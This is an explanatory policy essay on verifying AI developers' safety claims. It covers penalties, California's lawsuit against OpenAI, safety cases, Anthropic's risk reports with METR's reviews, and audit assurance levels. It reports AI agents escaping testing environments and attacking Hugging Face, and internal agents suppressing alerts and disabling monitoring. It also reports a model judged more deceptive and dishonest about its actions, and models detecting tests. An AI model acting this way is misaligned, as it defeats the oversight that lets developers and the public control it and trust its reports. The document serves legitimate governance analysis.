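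For the invented developer, the maximum European fine is the €1.5 billion used above, so it deters the lie only if p exceeds one third. Because the law covers negligence, it also gives companies a reason to look for failures they might otherwise miss. But the rule on misleading answers applies only after the Commission has asked for information, so it doesn't cover a misleading blog post.

### California's suit against OpenAI

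On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit was the first by a state over cyberattacks by the company's agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, and followed their attack on Hugging Face in July. Bonta relies on two laws much broader than SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that unsafe development and testing amounted to a public nuisance because it put a considerable number of people at risk.

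In the first claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. If staff saw the signs and the company kept giving the assurances, it was lying, and a large enough penalty might have stopped it. If staff missed the signs, the company was mistaken, and a penalty could have helped only by making it watch for them more carefully.

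Bonta's office said that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The state also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that the self-reported number doesn't mean 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

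Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's public statements. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Bonta also cites an early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Both admissions help the state argue that OpenAI's oversight was weaker than it had claimed, but neither shows what the company knew when it gave its assurances.

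OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and address its agents' behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

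Bonta seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. It would take 200,000 violations for one defendant's penalties to match a gain of $500 million, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. He also seeks injunctions and disgorgement, which means giving up profits from the misconduct. Disgorgement changes the deterrence condition to p(F + G) > G, because a developer that gets caught loses the gain as well as paying the fine. With a fine of €1.5 billion and a gain of €500 million, lying then stops being profitable when p exceeds a quarter instead of a third. Disgorgement does little without a substantial fine, because a developer that only has to return its gain is no worse off for having lied, and it keeps the money if it isn't caught.

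### Insiders and the chance of detection

A regulator rarely discovers on its own that the true rate is 95%. Outsiders can find some failures. Reuters notes that AI companies disclosed some breakouts by their agents only after independent researchers had discovered them. But the researchers could discover these breakouts because the agents had left traces on other people's systems. If an agent oversteps inside the company's own network, probably only the staff who read the logs will know.

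The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on whether those people report what they know. Suppose ten employees know that the 99% figure is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is above the one third needed to deter the lie. If fear of losing their jobs halves each person's chance, the chance of at least one report falls to about 22%, which is too low to deter the lie. This calculation optimistically assumes that one report is enough to prove the case. It also assumes that the employees act independently, which is doubtful because one dismissal can frighten all ten.

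SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same problem may not be covered. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

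OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, and the case shows how hard it can be to tell why an insider lost a job. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had examined the company's records of the attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

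Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies, and called the firing "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

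OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's note of 9 October, which describes a breach that went beyond what the researchers discussed in their open letter. The company also says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it has never fired anyone for doing so. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not say more specifically what the three had done.

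Outsiders can't tell from the public statements whether the firings were retaliatory. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and it may have good legal reasons not to describe a breach in public. But it could use the same words to describe a retaliatory firing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks the firings will chill speech whatever happened. He is probably right about the direction of the effect, since colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. Nobody outside the company can measure how large the effect is.

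SB 53 might not help an employee in Korbak's position. METR is a private organisation and isn't one of the recipients the law covers, so talking to its staff doesn't count as a protected report. His warnings inside the company might count if he made them to a superior and had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger of the kind the law describes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that several state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI, in a letter about the Hugging Face breach, to ensure that employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct don't suffer retaliation. California's suit now alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

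### Whether liability makes companies say less

A company can avoid penalties for false safety claims by making only claims too vague to be proven false. If a false claim about monitoring could bring a €1.5 billion penalty, the developer's lawyers might suggest replacing it with a statement that the company takes oversight seriously. No court could find that statement false, and the regulator would learn nothing from it.

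In the earlier figures, when penalties stopped every lie and nobody was overcautious, only the 28 developers that had found a problem stayed quiet, so silence was a sure sign of failure. Now suppose that one in five of the 72 developers with good test results also keeps quiet on legal advice. The remaining claims are as believable as before, at 0.83, but silence becomes ambiguous because about 28% of the silent developers have monitoring that works. A regulator that treated every silent developer as having failed would often be wrong, and developers with real problems could hide among the cautious ones.

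The usual reply is that the law can compel companies to speak. SB 53 does some of this by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Before the bill passed, a policy analyst writing for the industry group Chamber of Progress complained that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. The description is roughly accurate, but it is a weak objection if the aim is to make claims believable, because a penalty for missing paperwork stops a developer from hiding a problem by saying nothing. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without its transparency rules companies might face incentives to put growth ahead of safety.

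Investigators can also demand documents. The Alabama Attorney General's Office issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) under the state's consumer law in August 2026, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI the following month. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling.

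A lawsuit gives the state a stronger tool in discovery, which lets each side make the other hand over evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Even then, the account will come long after the attack, so discovery is a poor way to check a claim about agents running today.

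Compelling disclosure also yields only information that exists. A developer that has never staged attempts to test its monitoring has no miss rate to disclose, and fear of liability may make it less willing to measure one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster as a warning. That research found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, with safety problems persisting despite formal compliance.

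Kierans and colleagues nevertheless think that good records reduce liability for responsible developers. They cite a nuclear security study in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can significantly lower its liability. They also describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap test of its monitoring might be liable for the resulting harm even if its competitors skipped the test too.

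That gives a careful company a reason to measure and keep the results. The incentive is weaker for a company that suspects the results would be bad, because a record showing that it knew about a 95% rate and kept its agents running would be worse in court than no record. A regulator could remove the choice of whether to test by requiring the test, but would then have to decide what the test must show before the agents may run.

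## Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A regulator that requires a developer to test its monitoring has to decide what the results must show. With a safety case, the developer has to explain in writing, before the AI agents run, what its results show and why that is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also calls such arguments "defensible", which implies that somebody will challenge them.

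An official who hears only the 99% figure can examine little except the company's honesty. If the developer also gives its reasons, she can look for a weak one. Her opinion of the executives then matters less, because the quality of the argument doesn't depend on their honesty. It still matters somewhat, because the argument relies on facts about the agents and the tests, most of which she gets from the developer.

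### The parts and the process

The top claim is what the developer wants others to accept, in this case the 99% figure. The context specifies which agents the claim covers, which version of the monitoring, over what period, and where an agent's authorised scope ends. The developer divides the top claim into sub-claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each, such as test results or logs. Where it has no evidence, it states an assumption. It also lists the objections it knows about and either answers them or admits that it can't.

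*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. The boundary has to include the risks they are responsible for without making them answer for things they can't control. They then specify the operating conditions, and usually consider harm from intended use rather than from adversarial use. For the monitoring claim, the developer would have to say whether agents that contractors run on its systems count as its own. Restricting the case to intended use would make little sense, since the monitoring exists to catch agents doing what nobody intended. Long doubts that there is a clear way to apply these methods to advanced AI.

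The people who know the system draft the safety case. Others then look for missing hazards, gaps in the reasoning and evidence against it. Someone with authority accepts the case, rejects it or accepts it with conditions, for example that the agents have no internet access. The developer revises the case when it changes the system or when an incident contradicts one of the sub-claims. Long describes the process as running from development until the developer retires the system.

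### Who bears the burden of proof

To win its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California has to prove that OpenAI's assurances were false. Under a safety case regime, the developer would have to persuade the regulator first. The difference matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody has ever staged an attempt to exceed an agent's scope, neither the state nor the developer can show whether the 99% figure is true, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses.

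After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore oil companies to show that their installations were safe. Regulations made in 1992 barred operators from running an installation until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that AI companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability threshold, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. They leave open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have.

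Regulators could also have to rely on the developer's word to know when the duty to prove safety begins. Altman and Brockman favour defining the thresholds for this duty partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. A regulator that relied on such values would learn that a model had crossed a threshold only if the developer calculated and reported them honestly.

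Someone also has to decide how much proof is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk, which leaves open what risk is unacceptable. For the monitoring claim, the regulator would have to decide whether 99% is good enough for agents that can access a hospital's network. The developer can supply evidence about the rate but has no special authority on how much risk other people should bear.

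### A safety case for the monitoring claim

Suppose the developer's first draft of a safety case has four sub-claims. The developer has staged 1,000 attempts to exceed an agent's scope, and its monitoring flagged 990 of them.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Who produced it | Could the regulator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log covers all internal agents | A list of running agents, matched against cloud computing bills | The developer; a cloud provider issued the bills | Partly. It could ask the provider for the bills, but they don't cover the developer's own machines |
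| The staged attempts resemble real ones | Descriptions of the 1,000 staged attempts and of 40 real ones that staff found in the logs | The developer | Partly. It could read the descriptions, but couldn't tell what the staff had left out |
| The measured rate is high enough | 990 of 1,000 staged attempts flagged | The developer | Partly. It could check the arithmetic, but would have to repeat the test to check the count |
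| The system has not changed since the test | A record of changes to the agents and the monitoring | The developer | No, unless it had access to the systems |

The sub-claim about the measured rate is the easiest to attack. The monitoring caught exactly 99% of attempts in the test, but the developer claims at least 99%, and luck affects any sample. If the true rate were 98.5%, the monitoring would still miss ten or fewer attempts in about 12% of such tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten misses in 1,000 support a rate of only about 98.3%. Supporting a rate of 99% would require no more than four misses.

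An official can find this weakness by calculation, whatever she thinks of the company. The developer can then lower its claim to 98%, or improve the monitoring and test it again. However, repeating the test makes a lucky pass more likely. Monitoring that falls just short of 99% would pass the four-miss test by luck about 3% of the time, but if the developer ran the test ten times, it would have about a 25% chance of passing at least once. The official therefore needs to know how many times the developer ran the test, which only the developer can tell her.

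Gaps in the log weaken the safety case more than chance error in the test does. If 3% of attempts come from agents that the log doesn't cover, the monitoring can flag at most 97% of all attempts, however good it is. For monitoring that flags 99.5% of logged attempts to catch 99% of all attempts, no more than about 0.5% can come from agents outside the log. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in "most" deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. The claim about internal deployments is the kind of assurance the hypothetical developer needs, but a regulator would still have only the company's word for it.

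The staged attempts may also be easier to catch than real ones, particularly if models behave differently when tested. Suppose the monitoring flags 99.6% of attempts of the kinds the testers anticipated, but only 80% of attempts of a kind they didn't. If the unanticipated kind makes up 10% of real attempts, the monitoring flags 97.6% overall. If it makes up only 4%, the overall rate is still below 99%.

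The forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who points out that some problems may be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. For example, a failure that happens once in 2,000 tasks has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 1,000 test tasks, but it would happen about 500 times in a million tasks in deployment.

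The last sub-claim is needed because even an honestly reported figure can go out of date. A good safety case would list in advance the changes that void it, such as a new model or wider permissions. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. A regulator can then tell which changes matter, but still has to find out when one has happened.

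The earlier figures give a rough estimate of what safety cases add. Penalties that stopped every lie left 72 developers making the claim, 12 of which were honestly mistaken. If critics of their safety cases expose half of those mistakes, 60 of the remaining 66 developers are right, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 0.83 to 0.91. Without penalties, the 28 developers that know about their failures can also write safety cases. They choose the evidence, so suppose all 28 cases survive criticism. Then 60 of the remaining 94 developers are right, and the probability is 0.64, barely more than the 0.6 the regulator started with. On these assumptions, safety cases help find honest mistakes but do little about lies.

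### The Nimrod and Leveson's criticism

Older industries have had serious failures with safety cases. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft, working with the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the fleet. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 men on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned investigation by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had been the best chance to find the design flaws that put fuel close to a very hot air duct and led to the fire.

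The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work anyway.

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had most of the parts it should have had, including an independent adviser, but nobody had seriously tried to show that the aircraft was unsafe. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If its agents have run for a year without a serious incident, staff may assume that the monitoring works and look for documents that confirm it. But they can learn little from that record about attempts the monitoring missed.

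Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case format itself encourages confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe, even honest engineers, tend to notice the evidence that supports them and overlook the rest. She thought engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, and she complained that there was little careful evidence on how well safety cases work. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes the same worry about AI, that the task of "building an argument for safety" may encourage motivated reasoning.

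One reply is to reward people for finding faults in the safety case. The developer could pay a separate team a bonus for every staged attempt that gets past the monitoring. That team would look for the evidence that the safety case's writers are likely to overlook. QinetiQ's failure shows that an independent adviser isn't enough if it has little reason to look hard.

Authors can also be required to state the objections to their own argument, so that decision-makers see any that remain unanswered. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", partly to change how authors understood their task. But authors will tend to list the objections they can answer, and they can't list dangers they haven't thought of.

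Explicit confidence levels make it harder to hide a weak step. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four sub-claims about the monitoring. If her doubts about them are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they aren't independent, it could be from 60% to 90%. The 99% figure might still be true if a sub-claim failed, but the argument would no longer be a good reason to believe it. The reviewer's numbers are only judgements, but having to write down 66% will make it harder for her to call the argument compelling.

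Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from making researchers think more clearly, and says that working on them improved his own understanding of how to reduce AI risks. This is plausible, but it is mainly a reason for developers to write safety cases. A regulator who receives one also needs to know that somebody has already tried hard to refute its argument.

### From government research to OpenAI's training runs

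In 2024, safety cases for frontier AI were mostly proposals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published sketches of possible arguments and said that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. It wanted a "clear and checkable argument", ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but it did not set a target for that limit.

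The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests and researches frontier models, has done much of the work on methods for safety cases. It began with plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on autonomy and loss of control. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, argued that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and set out open questions about how to write them. Developers had by then published frameworks describing how they would measure and reduce risks. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, presented safety cases as a way to put those plans into action.

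A sketch that AISI published with Redwood Research, a nonprofit, resembles the monitoring example. It concerns an agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive data. To test the company's controls, one team builds models that try to steal data in a copy of the workplace. The argument depends on whether that team made its models good enough at stealing, and whether the controls work as well in real use as in the test.

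Anyone can criticise these publications, but they concern hypothetical systems, so rejecting one doesn't stop a release. AISI doesn't claim the power to reject real safety cases either. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but hopes the practices it helps to establish could later inform formal standards.

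OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further in what it said developers should have to do. It said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour appears at each level of capability.

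According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of misaligned actions. They also recommend keeping agent transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards. That would make the log better evidence, since staff couldn't quietly remove an embarrassing entry, although agents that were never logged would still be missing. The guidelines apply only to training with reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them all and still have no safety case for agents already working inside the company.

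In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz outlines the guidelines, which include written dissents, a statement of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Dissents are a sensible answer to Leveson if staff can write them without fear for their jobs, which is harder to assume after OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Mowshowitz would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement, but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

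He also wants an attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if something prevents it. The monitoring claim raises the same issue, because a developer that leaves out attempts that other safeguards blocked may measure something quite different.

In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review at each stage. The guidelines and the company's account of its process are public, but an outsider would need the completed case for a particular training run to find any weak step in the argument. The company says its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This arrangement does not give a regulator the power to reject a case.

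OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so people inside the company can evidently stop a release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about what it had done. On television, however, Altman treated the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. Commercial interest and safety therefore both favored shelving it. A better test would be whether OpenAI would shelve a model that customers would love if its head of safety wanted to stop it.

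### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders more of an argument to examine. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, the company publishes one every three to six months. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic promised only to "work towards" a practice of comprehensive public review by outsiders.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims in its section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. They include the claims that models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Several have sub-claims, and a list of limitations follows. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models and evaluates that monitoring. Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by Claude, which is hardly independent,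 since the assessment is about Claude models.

The public version is redacted, but METR has reviewed several of these reports and has usually seen more. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR saw the unredacted report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it found several sub-claims weak and suspected that Anthropic's tests were less sensitive than they seemed because the model could detect that it was being tested. METR also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed.

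METR (2026) was harsher in May about another part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey was uninformative because its sample was small and its questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

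METR still agreed with the conclusion, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. By May it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. In the March review, it also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This track record is legitimate evidence, but relying on it resembles the reasoning that misled people about the Nimrod, and weeks of use are much weaker evidence than 30 years of flying. It was also unavailable when Anthropic decided to release the model, so if reviewers need it to accept the conclusion, the safety case was too weak at the time of that decision.

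METR reviewed two parts of the August report under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but the reviewers say it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A veto could keep the most critical reviews from the public, although METR's criticism in May was published.

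METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

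METR could publish that disagreement, but it couldn't make Anthropic act as though its models had crossed the threshold. The review also appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covers. Anthropic had updated the threshold since its previous report. The change may have had merit, but a developer that writes both the argument and the standard can meet its burden of proof more easily than an oil company could with the British regulator. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could also request an outside review but had not done so when the August report came out.

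Anthropic also admitted in the August report that its classifiers, which screen conversations for signs of biological weapons work, had been off for some of the contractors who rate its models' answers. It had wrongly assumed this safeguard was working. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company downgraded its February verdict as a result. The lapse lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people, according to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*. Anthropic later reviewed the exchanges and found 1,197 potentially worrying conversations. It says its manual review found no clearly concerning use that would have given anyone significant help with a chemical or biological threat.

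The monitoring claim could fail in the same way if the log doesn't cover all agents. A classifier can catch nearly everything it checks and still miss a whole group of users whose conversations never reach it. A reviewer who checked only the reasoning would probably have found nothing wrong, because the argument holds if the classifiers are on. Someone had to look at the traffic to catch the error. Anthropic corrected its assessment in public, so the revision step worked, but only after the safeguard had been off for 11 months.

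### Whether a safety case could stop a dangerous release

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that giving outside auditors the power to reject safety cases would work. Under the system he considers, a company must convince the auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they find the argument unconvincing. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so he expects the auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgement. With strong pressure to keep going, companies would continue much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also treat some companies more leniently for reasons unrelated to safety.

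Westover also objects that a dangerous deployment is only one of the risks, since someone could steal a model or the methods behind it before the company had deployed anything. He compares waiting for a safety case to fail with braking only at the edge of a cliff, and would restrict AI research by law while a science of risk assessment develops. He acknowledges, though, that safety cases could hold up AI for too long, which could delay its benefits or let an adversary get ahead.

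If nobody can make a compelling case, a regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers should reject every case it receives. Westover in effect predicts that it won't, because officials under pressure will quietly lower the standard. The Nimrod example makes this plausible. A regulator could make the standard harder to lower quietly by publishing in advance what would count as failure, such as more than four misses in 1,000 staged attempts, because an official who wanted to accept five would then have to explain why.

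That works best for narrow, measurable claims. The monitoring claim includes a rate, so even critics who distrust the developer can agree on which results would count against it. Anthropic's August report also has to support the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". No number of staged attempts would settle that, and competent reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the same evidence justifies "very unlikely".

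## Outside audits and embedded evaluators

The reviewers who found weak steps in Anthropic's risk reports worked largely from documents and data that Anthropic gave them. Someone from outside the developer has to rerun the test or search the logs to check whether 990 of 1,000 staged attempts triggered an alert. An audit is an examination in which an outside party applies stated criteria and reaches a stated conclusion. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer, with access to its internal models, records or staff. Embedded evaluators can carry out audits, but some mainly help the company find faults, which is useful but gives a regulator much less evidence.

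### How an audit works

An audit of the monitoring claim would begin by setting criteria, because "at least 99% of attempts" is still too vague to test. Someone has to decide what counts as an attempt, how quickly an alert must appear and how many misses would refute the claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to define such measures themselves instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. They also want to stop companies from gaming the criteria. A developer that saw the auditor's staged attempts in advance, for example, could tune its alerts to catch exactly those.

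The scope specifies which agents, machines and dates the audit covers. The paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) warns of "abstraction errors", where an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. An auditor who tested only the developer's coding agents and then vouched for all "our internal AI agents" would be making this error.

Then the auditor negotiates access. With black-box access, it can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. For the monitoring claim, access to the model matters less than access to the logs, the list of running agents and the engineers who answer the alerts.

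The auditor could stage its own attempts, rerun some of the developer's, and draw a random sample of logs. It would also ask engineers separately what happens when the monitoring misses something. Much of the value comes from comparing sources. If the cloud provider's bills imply 400 running agents and the log lists 380, then 20 agents may be missing from the log, which the auditor could not discover by testing only the 380.

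The auditor should state how confident it is in its conclusion, what it didn't examine and which changes would make the finding out of date. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have a chance to correct factual errors first, without influencing the verdict. It can be hard to tell a correction from an attempt at influence, since a developer that objects to the word "failed" may be pointing out an inaccuracy or may just dislike how it sounds.

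Publication comes last. Under the proposal, boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Readers of a redacted report need to know whether the missing parts mattered. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted otherwise, METR knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions.

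### Levels of assurance

Accountants give two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. It requires enough evidence for a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts present its finances fairly. Limited assurance requires less work, mostly asking questions and looking for odd figures, and the accountant reports only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong.

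Readers of a press release can easily miss the difference between a positive opinion, such as "The monitoring flags at least 99% of attempts," and a statement such as "We found nothing to suggest that the figure is wrong." An auditor who had looked at very little could honestly write the second statement.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which they call limited assurance, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months testing one system from outside, with a little non-public information. The team accepts most of what the developer tells it without checking. It might notice that the developer has no written rule about who reads the alerts, but it would probably not find out if staff were ignoring an existing rule.

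An AAL-2, or moderate assurance, audit takes months at least. The auditors interview staff in several departments, sample the logs and rerun some of the company's own tests. They also check that the system they are examining is the one the company uses. They could discover that the developer had left out a bad round of tests, but they still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

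An AAL-3 audit runs for years, and the auditors may examine any system or decision. Someone other than the company has to pay them. They would uncover most concealment, though perhaps not collusion between several parties or tampering with their monitoring tools. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-funded company determined to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections and check the hardware itself. Brundage and colleagues call the result "treaty-grade" because they have in mind rival states verifying each other's promises.

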